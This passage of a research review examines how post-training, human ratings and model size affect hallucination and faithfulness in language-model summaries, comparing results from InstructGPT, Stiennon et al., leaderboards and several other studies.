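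For CNN/Daily Mail, each prompt contained an article and a request to summarize it in three sentences. The researchers ran the six OpenAI models once with this prompt alone and once with it preceded by five worked examples. To fit the examples into the prompt, they chose very short articles of 50 to 150 tokens. Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged whether each summary was faithful to the article, answering yes or no, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The faithfulness score is the average of the yes-or-no answers, so a score of 0.97 corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 3%.

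| Faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail | 350M | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Instruct, no examples | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instruct, five examples | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Subtracting one score from another gives the effects of post-training and of size.

| Condition | Effect of post-training at 350M, 6.7B and 175B | Effect of going from 350M to 175B |
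|---|---|---|
| No examples | +0.59, +0.68, +0.23 | GPT-3 +0.47, Instruct +0.11 |
| Five examples | −0.02, −0.01, −0.01 | GPT-3 +0.13, Instruct +0.14 |

Without examples in the prompt, post-training seems to matter far more than size. The smallest Instruct model beats the largest base model, which has 500 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, is the key to summarizing without examples. With five examples, the effect of post-training on faithfulness disappears. The effect of size shrinks for the base models but not for the Instruct models. In both groups, most of the size effect occurs between 350M and 6.7B parameters.

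#### Why the gap disappears

A failure to do the task could account for the whole gap. Suppose that a base model writes a real summary for a share *d* of the articles, that a share *h* of those summaries contain source errors, and that raters mark everything else it writes as unfaithful. Then

share marked unfaithful = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*).

For the 6.7B base model, 71% of outputs were marked unfaithful without examples and 3% with them. If 3% is its true hallucination rate when it summarizes, the formula gives a *d* of 0.30. This would mean that without examples, the model summarized about three articles in ten, and did so as accurately as it did with examples. The same calculation gives a *d* of about 0.34 for the 350M model and 0.77 for the 175B model.

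The relevance ratings fit this account. The three base models averaged 1.84, 1.93 and 3.50 out of 5 without examples, and 3.85, 4.17 and 4.34 with them. The calculation assumes that the examples only showed the models what to do. If the examples also made the models attend more closely to the article, some of the original errors were misreadings.

#### How far to trust the result

With 100 summaries per model, differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful. At 350M, the margin of error for the difference between the base and post-trained versions is about 10 points, so post-training could have improved faithfulness by as much as 8 points without the study detecting it. The margins are narrower at the larger sizes, but the base models already scored 0.97 and 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement, and harder articles might have revealed a difference.

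The crowd workers were also fairly lenient, marking only 16% of the collection's own reference summaries as unfaithful. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) checked 100 references from the same collection themselves and had to correct about 30%. If the crowd workers overlooked half of all errors, the models' true hallucination rates were about twice as high as the scores imply. This would hide a benefit of post-training only if the workers also overlooked more errors in the base models' summaries than in the Instruct models'.

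The pairs are not perfectly matched either. The largest Instruct model is a second version, while the two smaller ones are first versions. Zhang and colleagues also had to infer from the product names how OpenAI had trained the models. But base models from other developers also did well with five examples. Cohere's 52B model scored 0.99, Meta's OPT 175B 0.96 and Tsinghua University's GLM 130B 0.94. Anthropic's post-trained 52B model scored 0.94.

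Post-training did improve other qualities. With five examples, the 6.7B Instruct model scored 4.30 for coherence and 4.43 for relevance, compared with 3.87 and 4.17 for its base model. Readers could therefore prefer the post-trained model's summaries even though the summaries were no more faithful. On these articles, the results match the mechanistic explanation, which predicts little change once both models follow the instruction. They show no sign of the large fall in source errors that the rater-verification explanation predicts.

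### When the examples are unfaithful

The XSum results are less clear. Here the prompt asked for a single sentence.

| Faithfulness on XSum | 350M | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, no examples | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3, five examples | — | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Instruct, five examples | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The first row is further evidence that scores from prompts without examples depend on whether the model does the task. The 6.7B base model scored 0.77 on these articles, with a relevance rating of 3.39, but 0.29 on CNN/Daily Mail, with a relevance rating of 1.93. Its reading ability can hardly differ that much between two collections of news stories. The one-sentence summaries requested here were probably easier to produce than the three-sentence summaries requested for CNN/Daily Mail.

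With five examples, the Instruct models still lead by 10 points at 6.7B and 8 points at 175B. Each gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error, but both are in the same direction. The 350M base model produced only empty outputs, so it has no score.

The five examples probably contained unsupported details. They came from XSum, and raters judged only 37% of the reference summaries for its test articles to be faithful, because journalists had included details that the articles didn't support. With the examples, the largest Instruct model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The largest base model's fell from 0.80 to 0.69, even as its coherence rating rose from 2.78 to 4.69. The base model evidently learned from the examples to write a fluent sentence in the BBC's style, including unsupported details.

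The Instruct models' remaining advantage therefore has two possible explanations. Post-training may have made them more faithful, or it may have made them less likely to imitate bad examples. The effect of size is hard to interpret for the same reason. Both versions scored lower at 175B than at 6.7B, perhaps because larger models imitate the examples more closely.

Faithful examples would settle the question. Zhang and colleagues commissioned better summaries from freelance writers, and raters judged 93% of a sample to be faithful, but they used these summaries for comparison with the largest Instruct model and to test automatic metrics. In that comparison, the passages the model copied from the article averaged 12 words, against 2 for the freelancers, so a comparison of base and post-trained models would also have to account for copying.

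### Which summary the model finds more probable

Tam and colleagues created the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark, the main likelihood test for summaries. Each item has an article and two summaries. One is the reference summary, which the researchers corrected wherever the article did not support it. The other comes from a summarization model and makes a claim the article does not support. The researchers used labels from an earlier study for the unfaithful CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and two of the researchers checked each of the other summaries. The benchmark has 3,124 pairs for 500 XSum articles and 457 pairs for 96 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

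One article reports that a prize for African leaders has had no winner for the fourth time in five years. The faithful summary says the prize has gone unclaimed again, while the unfaithful one says the winner has been announced. BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion parameters, favoured the unfaithful summary.

Comparing raw probabilities would be unfair in two ways. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so short summaries would have an advantage. A summary can also be probable because it sounds like ordinary news, whatever the article says. Tam and colleagues therefore used the score

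(log *P*(summary | article) − log *P*(summary)) ÷ number of tokens in the summary,

which measures how much the article raises the probability of the summary, averaged over its tokens. Suppose that a ten-token summary has a log probability of −20 with the article and −35 without it. Its score is 1.5. If the figures for a rival summary of the same length are −18 and −26, its score is 0.8. The rival is more probable overall, but the article contributes less to that probability, so the first summary wins. Choosing at random would be correct half the time.

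#### Small gains from size

The table shows how often base models gave the faithful summary the higher score on XSum.

| Family | Correct choices, smallest model first |
|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3B 69.7%, 2.7B 71.3%, 6.7B 71.3%, 13B 72.9%, 30B 73.8%, 66B 73.9%, 175B 75.1% |
| BLOOM | 1.1B 68.8%, 1.7B 70.5%, 3B 72.6%, 7.1B 71.8%, 176B 72.4% |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 1.3B 72.1%, 2.7B 72.3%, 6B 75.4%, 20B 73.4% |

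OPT improves most steadily, with wrong choices falling from 30.3% to 24.9%, or by less than a fifth, as its size increases 135-fold. BLOOM stops improving at 3B. No rater had ever marked down an error by these models, so the improvement fits the mechanistic explanation, but it is small. This may be partly because of the type of error. Tam and colleagues found that the summaries that misled BLOOM contained false additions rather than misused material from the article. A model that is better at finding details in an article is not necessarily better at noticing that a detail in the summary is missing from the article.

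These scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. OPT 175B chose correctly 75.1% of the time with the rule above and 60.0% without dividing by length. It scored 48.1% with raw log probability and 34.4%, well below chance, with log probability per token. The direction of the size effect is more robust, since the largest OPT model beat the smallest under all four rules.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the unfaithful summaries consist of sentences copied from the article that mislead when placed together. In one, a statement by a state commission precedes a quotation from the company it has fined, so "we" in the quotation appears to mean the commission. No model chose the faithful summary in more than 18% of pairs, and most did so in about 10%. Models also preferred copied summaries when those were faithful, so the low scores mainly reflect a preference for copied text.

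#### Fine-tuning that helps with one kind of error and hurts with another

The benchmark also includes FLAN-T5, which Google trained with supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks that included XSum, without using human ratings of the model's responses. T5-LM-Adapt is a base model that comes in the same sizes. Tam and colleagues tested both models on the XSum pairs and on two other kinds of unfaithful summary. The first was the original reference, before the researchers removed its unsupported details. The second was a reference that a program had altered by inserting a "not" or swapping a name, number, date or pronoun.

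| Share of correct choices against | T5-LM-Adapt 3B | FLAN-T5 3B | T5-LM-Adapt 11B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries by other models | 68.7% | 59.9% | 69.8% | 63.7% |
| References with unsupported details | 81.3% | 58.1% | 81.7% | 59.0% |
| References with an altered fact | 78.7% | 87.3% | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The fine-tuned models were much worse than the base models at rejecting unsupported additions and better at rejecting altered facts, which are mostly contradictions. They did worse on additions under all four scoring rules. They did better on altered facts under three, and under the fourth the base and fine-tuned models were nearly equal. The fine-tuned models probably did worse on additions because training on the journalists' summaries led them to accept details from outside the article, as the worked examples seem to have done with GPT-3. The improvement on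 altered facts is harder to interpret because the altered summaries often read awkwardly, and a model could reject them for that alone.

A single hallucination rate could therefore rise or fall after fine-tuning, depending on how many errors of each kind the test happened to contain.

#### The same models with an instruction and without

*Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's base model LLaMA 7B with Vicuna and Alpaca, two versions of it that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models scored existing summaries for faithfulness, and the researchers measured how well these scores correlated with human ratings on five datasets.

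They first asked each model for a rating. Even with the best of several prompts, LLaMA's ratings were close to useless, with correlations with the human ratings ranging from −0.07 to 0.10. Vicuna's correlations were somewhat higher, from 0.07 to 0.19.

The next score was calculated from probabilities. Its most effective component compares the summary's probability given the article alone with its probability when a copy of the summary is placed before the article. The copy raises the probability only a little if the article already supports the summary, and much more if it doesn't. With the full score, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.72 for LLaMA, 0.24 to 0.73 for Vicuna and 0.24 to 0.71 for Alpaca.

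The base model could therefore distinguish faithful from unfaithful summaries about as well as the models fine-tuned from it, but the instruction had obscured this. The 7B model beat a 3B model on all five datasets, but a 13B model was not consistently better than the 7B model.

Hong and colleagues found that models were better at judging whether text was faithful than at producing faithful text. So a base model and its post-trained version could score the same on a likelihood test but make different numbers of errors in their summaries.

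### Averages over many tasks

The Hallucinations Leaderboard, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, is unusual in listing base models beside post-trained ones. Despite its name, it doesn't report a hallucination rate. Its faithfulness score is an average over several kinds of task:

- summaries of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail articles, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the reference summary
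- questions about supplied passages, some of them unanswerable and some with an altered fact in the passage
- tests of whether a model follows instructions
- tests of whether it can detect hallucinations in other text.

A separate factuality score covers tasks without a source, such as trivia questions. The first table shows how each score changed from a base model to a post-trained version.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Faithfulness | Factuality |
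|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The second gives the scores by size.

| Family | Faithfulness, smallest model first | Factuality, smallest model first |
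|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 32.1, 33.9, 34.3 | 25.0, 28.4, 29.9 |
| BLOOM 560M, 1.7B, 7.1B | 34.3, 35.2, 38.4 | 26.5, 28.8, 32.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B | 37.9, 39.8 | 40.1, 44.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B | 38.7, 42.3 | 42.5, 44.6 |

Post-training raised faithfulness in five of seven cases, with an average gain of 1.5 points across all seven. Increasing the size of base Llama 2 from 7B to 13B raised faithfulness slightly more, by 1.8 points. Post-training raised factuality in four cases and lowered it in three, and without Vicuna the average change would be slightly negative. Larger models scored higher on both measures in every family, usually with a bigger gain in factuality than in faithfulness.

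The first table is weak support for the rater-verification explanation. Post-training helped more consistently where the model had a source to follow, but the faithfulness score includes tests of instruction-following, which most of this training aims to improve. Hong and colleagues attribute the gain of Mistral 7B Instruct mainly to instructions and summarization. The summarization scores are also doubtful evidence of faithfulness, because ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches the reference. On XSum, where most references contain source errors, a summary can lose points by leaving out an unsupported detail. Zephyr's result also fits the explanation poorly. Hong and colleagues chose Zephyr to represent training on human preferences, and its faithfulness score was 2.5 points below its base model's.

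### Claims that need a source

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) compares base and post-trained versions of Google's chatbot of the same name at three sizes, although in conversation instead of summarization. It measures *groundedness*, the share of responses with claims about the world that raters could confirm from a known source. Three crowd workers judged each of 784 responses per model.

| Groundedness | 2B | 8B | 137B |
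|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned model with search | 53.0% | 64.6% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning added between 8 and 17.5 points to the groundedness score. Going from 2B to 137B added 12.9 points to the base model and 20.2 to the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning and scale reinforced each other. At 137B, about 85% of the fine-tuned model's responses made claims, compared with about 71% of the base model's, so the fine-tuned model did not gain by saying less. These percentages come from dividing the share of all responses that contained a supported claim by the groundedness score.

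These figures are of little use for measuring source errors, because the base model had no document and had to rely on memory, while the fine-tuned model could look things up. In one conversation, the fine-tuned model wrote in its first draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched for both names, found nothing to support the claim and wrote instead about Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement, which a search result mentioned.

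Most of the improvement, however, came before the model learned to search. Google fine-tuned the 137B model in two stages. In the first, the model learned from human ratings to filter and rank its own candidate replies by quality and safety. This stage raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9% without groundedness data or access to search. The second stage, which taught the model to search and revise, added the last 5.3 points. Human ratings can thus reduce unsupported claims even when raters have no document to check. The rater-verification explanation is compatible with such gains, but it predicts that they will be smaller than the gains on source errors, which Thoppilan and colleagues did not measure.

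### Evidence from newer models

Most of these comparisons involve models from 2023 or earlier, and researchers seem not to have repeated the GPT-3 experiment on current ones. Recent work on summaries more often compares models of different sizes. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, Llama 3.2 1B wrote unfaithful summaries for 64% of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 70% of XSum articles, compared with 17% and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. On SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations, the rates were 83% and 30%. In the unfaithful SAMSum summaries, an average of 42.6% of the smaller model's tokens were hallucinated, compared with 22.9% of the larger model's. These differences confirm that size still matters among small models, but they don't isolate the effect of post-training.

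*Emergent Unfaithfulness* compares the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3 7B, a recent model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. The researchers collected faithful and unfaithful summaries that the final version had written, then measured how often each earlier version assigned a higher likelihood to a faithful summary than to an unfaithful one. Because every version scores the same summaries, a base model's failure to follow instructions can't affect the result.

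The documents are short reports, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The claim often conflicts with what the model has learned, and post-trained models sometimes soften the claim or contradict it without comment.

Every version of OLMo preferred the faithful summary more often than not. The effect of post-training depended on the subject. The final version preferred faithful summaries more often than the base model did for factual and mathematical claims and for contested questions of history, politics and science, but less often for health misinformation, social bias and other sensitive material. A test based on ordinary news articles would miss most of this decline, because such articles rarely make claims that a model has learned to resist.

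## Separating human demonstrations from human ratings

Comparing a base model with its finished version doesn't show which stage of post-training reduced hallucinations. The rater-verification explanation predicts that most of the drop comes during preference training, although people who write example summaries also supply human judgment. In the best-known case where a developer counted errors after each stage, the drop came before preference training, which then partly reversed it.

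### InstructGPT stage by stage

OpenAI's contractors first wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT and then ranked its responses. The often-quoted fall in hallucination rate from 41% to 21% compares GPT-3 with the final models and leaves out the models trained only on demonstrations. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing the final models, also covers the demonstration-only models, with results combined across sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

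| Measure | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on tasks with a supplied text (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Training on demonstrations cut the rate of made-up information by about four-fifths, and training on ratings then more than doubled it. The post does not explain why its final figure is lower than the paper's 21%, but the supervised model has the lowest rate whichever figure is right.

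TruthfulQA contains 817 questions with no accompanying document, many of them about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Demonstrations made little difference to the score, while ratings doubled it. The rater-verification explanation predicts the opposite, because it implies that ratings should help most when raters have a text to check against. TruthfulQA is an imperfect test, since raters may recognize a common myth without looking anything up. Ouyang and colleagues also told their labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, which helps on trick questions.

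#### Why ratings might add errors

The labelers could evidently see many of the errors, since they marked which responses in the evaluation contained made-up information. The same contractors had supplied the rankings for training, but there they had put helpfulness first, whereas in the evaluation they put truthfulness first. A labeler could reasonably have ranked a fuller answer higher in training despite noticing a small made-up detail in it. If so, the ratings failed to reduce source errors because of OpenAI's instructions.

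The reward model may also have missed some of what the labelers noticed, and reinforcement learning can only remove errors that the reward model penalizes. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model for every size of InstructGPT, including 175B, and it predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group only 69.6% of the time.

Response length is a third possible explanation. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their supervised models sometimes wrote very short responses, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong. If every statement were equally likely to be wrong, the final models' responses would have to be 2.3 times as long as the supervised models' for length alone to raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%, or 2.9 times as long to raise it to 21%. Length could explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

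The comparison in the table also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of demonstrations and ratings. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best version of the supervised model, so human ratings had a small influence on that model too. Part of GPT-3's 41.4% hallucination rate must come from failures to do the task. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. Demonstrations would fix such failures even if they didn't improve the model's reading comprehension.

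#### Reading scores at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues also ran three public tests of reading comprehension. SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC contain questions about a passage, including some that the passage cannot answer, and DROP requires counting or comparing figures in a passage. The next table shows the average of the three F1 scores when the prompt included worked examples.

| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
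|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 50.1 |
| Demonstrations | 35.5 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| Demonstrations, then ratings | 33.8 | 40.0 | 38.6 |
| Demonstrations, then ratings mixed with text prediction | 40.5 | 45.2 | 50.1 |

The last row shows InstructGPT, whose largest model lost more than 11 points after reinforcement learning on ratings alone. OpenAI recovered those points by also training the model to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The finished models scored almost the same as GPT-3 at every size, and both gained about 10 points between 1.3B and 175B parameters.

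This supports the mechanistic explanation, since reading scores rose with size and depended on text prediction. The demonstrations improved reading scores by no more than a fraction of a point at any size, so they probably lowered the hallucination rate by teaching the models to do the task and to stop when it was done.

F1 is a crude measure here because it scores a correct answer lower inside a long sentence than alone, so some of the loss from training on ratings could reflect a change in style. Without worked examples, InstructGPT's average was below GPT-3's at all three sizes.

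### Ratings devoted entirely to summaries

Summaries were a small part of InstructGPT's training data, but they were all of it in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers started with GPT-3-style base models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters and fine-tuned them on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own short summaries. Hired labelers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF.

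In this study, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on feedback beat the supervised models on all four, though the largest gain was in coverage. A summary that said anything not in the post, however minor, could get at most 5 for accuracy.

There is also direct evidence that the labelers' preferences contained information about whether a summary matched its source. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the 1.3B model did so 92.9% of the time. On news articles, they examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Ten of those reference summaries contained information that was missing from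 the article. The labelers had no way of knowing that this information might be true, and marked the summaries down.

#### What the supervised models had learned from

The supervised models had imitated Reddit users, whereas InstructGPT's had imitated paid contractors following instructions. A poster knows the whole story and may include details in the summary that the post leaves out, much as the BBC's journalists did. One poster wrote that he was about to go on his first ever date, but the reference summary calls it his first date after three years in a relationship. The ratings may therefore have corrected errors that better demonstrations would not have introduced.

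To separate the effect of ratings from that of demonstrations, Stiennon and colleagues would have needed a baseline model trained on careful demonstrations that took as much labeler time as the comparisons, which they considered too expensive. Their result therefore shows that ratings can improve on poor demonstrations, but leaves open whether they improve on good ones. InstructGPT's figures suggest that they may not.

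Even here, the labelers' instructions for comparing summaries put accuracy third in a list of six qualities, ordered roughly by weight, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one example, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary said that she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not said. The second said only that she expected to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed most of the post. Four of the seven labelers chose the first. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often labelers make such choices.

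#### Size and feedback on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which they had not used for fine-tuning. The next table gives the labelers' scores for overall quality.

| Training | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on ratings | 4.86 | 5.25 |

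Training on human ratings raised quality scores more than a fivefold increase in model size did. But quality is a poor proxy for faithfulness because it closely tracked coverage. The model trained on ratings also wrote longer summaries, averaging 175 characters at 6.7B, compared with 127 for the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 characters raised the ratings-trained model's score by 0.87, so at equal length its lead would shrink from 0.84 to about 0.42.

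More copying does not explain the gain at 6.7B. The share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appeared in the article fell from 57% to 51% after training on ratings. The share was 76% for the base model, so a base model could make few source errors on news simply by copying sentences.

The reward model had its own bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the better version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. If InstructGPT's reward model had a similar bias, it could have encouraged longer responses, in which additions are more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also found that training a model hard enough against an early reward model eventually made its summaries worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

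### Training on top-rated responses

Some models that people call RLHF models were not trained with reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it noted that the versions then on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. Its later documentation described that method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on responses from its own models that labelers had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used this method for text-davinci-002, released in 2022, but trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model.

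In the GPT-3 experiment on news summaries, worked examples closed the gap between base and post-trained models. The largest Instruct model in that experiment, text-davinci-002, was trained by imitation, so its near-perfect faithfulness on CNN and Daily Mail articles without worked examples is a result of imitation and is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

Human raters could still have contributed by deciding which responses the model imitated. Suppose that 20% of a model's summaries contain a source error, and that raters give the top score to 30% of the faithful summaries and 10% of the unfaithful ones. For every 100 summaries rated, the selected set then contains 24 faithful summaries and 2 unfaithful ones, an error rate of 7.7%. A model that imitated this set perfectly would have the same error rate, without any reward model. If the raters noticed none of the errors, the rate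 would stay at 20%.

Training a model to imitate selected responses leaves rejected summaries out of the training data, whereas RLHF and DPO make them less likely. Both approaches rely on the same human judgment, so a fall in errors during a stage labelled "supervised" does not by itself rule out the rater-verification explanation. The supervised models in the InstructGPT paper are a cleaner case, because people wrote the demonstrations.

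### Different training on the same base model

Vectara's first leaderboard allows two comparisons between models that started from the same or nearly the same base. The rates are from August 2025.

| Base | Model | Main post-training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | Demonstrations, then RLHF with human ratings | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Orca 2 13B | Imitation of stronger models' responses | 2.5% |
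| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Instruction tuning, details unpublished | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Neural Chat 7B | Imitation, then DPO without human ratings | 2.6% |

Meta collected more than a million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat models. Microsoft trained Orca 2 without RLHF, mostly on responses from ChatGPT, with some from GPT-4. On 831 documents, Meta's model had about 87 flagged summaries and Microsoft's about 21, a gap far too large to be chance. So a large number of human ratings did not ensure a low rate, and a model could achieve one without being trained directly on such ratings.

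The qualification matters because OpenAI had trained both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on human ratings. If training on those ratings made the models stick to their sources, Orca 2 could have learned to do the same by imitating them. Microsoft may also have chosen more training examples that included a source text than Meta did. The raters for Llama 2 judged helpfulness and safety across all kinds of conversation, so few of their comparisons may have depended on whether a response was faithful to its source.

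Summary length cannot explain much of this gap. If both models made errors equally often per word, Llama 2 Chat's summaries would have to be more than four times as long as Orca 2's, and chat models on that leaderboard usually differ much less in length.

Length explains more of the gap in the Mistral pair. If the summaries by Mistral's own model were cut to Neural Chat's average of 61 words, with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would fall from 9.5% to about 6.0%, closing roughly half of the gap. The base models also differ slightly, because Intel built Neural Chat on the first release of Mistral 7B, while Mistral built its instruction-following model on a later one.

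Neural Chat did have preference training, but no one rated its training pairs. Intel used a public dataset that treats responses from OpenAI's models as preferred and those from Llama 2 13B Chat as rejected. Preference training without human ratings does not reliably improve faithfulness either. Zephyr, another Mistral model, was trained with DPO on a model's judgments and scored below its base model on the Hallucinations Leaderboard.

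### When instruction tuning weakens the use of documents

In the InstructGPT figures, demonstrations appear to be the more effective stage. But other experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can make a model rely less on the text in its prompt, depending on the examples and the length of training.

#### A rise followed by a fall

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models repeatedly during supervised fine-tuning instead of only at the end. It used three base models of about 7B parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia) and three public instruction datasets. The test prompts contradicted what the models had memorized. Some contained biographies of real people with altered facts, and others described made-up world events. Another test asked the model to finish a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" at the end of "Absence makes the heart grow".

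Llama 2 7B followed the prompt about 30% of the time before fine-tuning on one of the datasets. The rate rose to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and all three datasets. Meanwhile, scores kept improving on standard tests, including one of answering questions from an ordinary passage, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

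The researchers trace the fall to training examples in which the model can answer the question without the passage. If a passage says Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument she played, the model has to read the passage because it has never heard of Emmy. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory.

Fine-tuning minimizes the loss, which for each answer is −log of the probability that the model gives it. If the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 5% for Emmy and 50% for Einstein, the losses are about 3.0 and 0.7. The Emmy examples contribute most of the loss, so training pushes the model to read the passage. Once it has learned to do so, the loss might be 0.05 on the Emmy examples and still 0.2 on the Einstein examples. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the Einstein examples, and the model can reduce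 it by using its memory more. Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer transformer. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though they do not claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

They ruled out two simpler explanations. The fall persisted when they removed training examples that overlapped with the test facts, so the model was not just memorizing those facts. It also persisted when they trained only on examples that came with a context (about 30% of one dataset), so a shortage of such examples was not the whole cause. Adding examples with deliberately false passages helped only on tasks similar to those examples.

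The experiment tested conflicts with stored knowledge, which ordinary news summaries seldom involve. Llama 2 7B also finished fine-tuning slightly better than the base model. OpenAI trained its supervised GPT-3 models for 16 passes through the demonstrations, whereas the peak in Goyal and colleagues' experiments often came before the end of the first pass. Those GPT-3 models still had the lowest rate of made-up information. Evidently, long fine-tuning does not have to raise the hallucination rate when people write the examples for the relevant tasks.

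#### A specialist that loses its training

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the faithfulness of summaries and longer answers. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize news articles and answer questions from supplied passages, then fine-tuned the same model on general instructions, such as requests for advice or creative writing.

An automatic classifier scored how well the source supported each sentence. On tasks that called for rewording, the average support score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after the second round. The score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Overlap with the reference answers, the usual measure of summary quality, hardly changed (0.34 before and 0.32 after), so it would not have shown the drop in source support.

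Longer responses might have explained the drop in faithfulness, since the instruction examples averaged 305 tokens and the news summaries 76. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at responses no longer than the reference answer. Faithfulness also fell substantially for these, though less than for long responses.

The design exaggerates the loss of faithfulness a developer would see in practice. To keep the two rounds of training distinct, Wu and colleagues removed all examples with a context from the instruction data, so the second round gave the model no practice in using a document. That round also started from a specially trained model, whose faithfulness could fall further than a base model's. The study shows that general demonstrations do not preserve faithfulness by themselves, but it does not show that they lower it in a model that never had special training.

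Reversing the order of training had the opposite effect. When the researchers took Vicuna, which others had already fine-tuned on conversations, and trained it on tasks with supplied texts, it became more faithful but scored 37.9% lower on following instructions. Mixing the two kinds of data helped somewhat. It worked better to have the mixed model write several responses, keep those that programs scored highest, and fine-tune the model on about 8,000 of them. This method resembles the one used for text-davinci-002, except that programs rather than human labelers scored the responses.

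#### What the chat format changes

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that fine-tuned models became worse at using information in the prompt. The loss appeared when they applied the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Few instructions in the three datasets they examined depended on a supplied text, and they suggest that the models therefore learned to give less weight to whatever the user supplies. Marking the training examples that did depend on the context improved results on tasks that required it.

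If the chat format is responsible, a model may keep the ability to read the document after fine-tuning but not fully use it. Internal evidence from *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The paper compared base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, looking for the attention heads that determine whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict. On average, the lists of important heads for the two versions of a model overlapped by 60% to 82%, and suppressing the heads that favour the prompt made both versions follow it less. Post-training had mainly changed how strongly the same heads acted.

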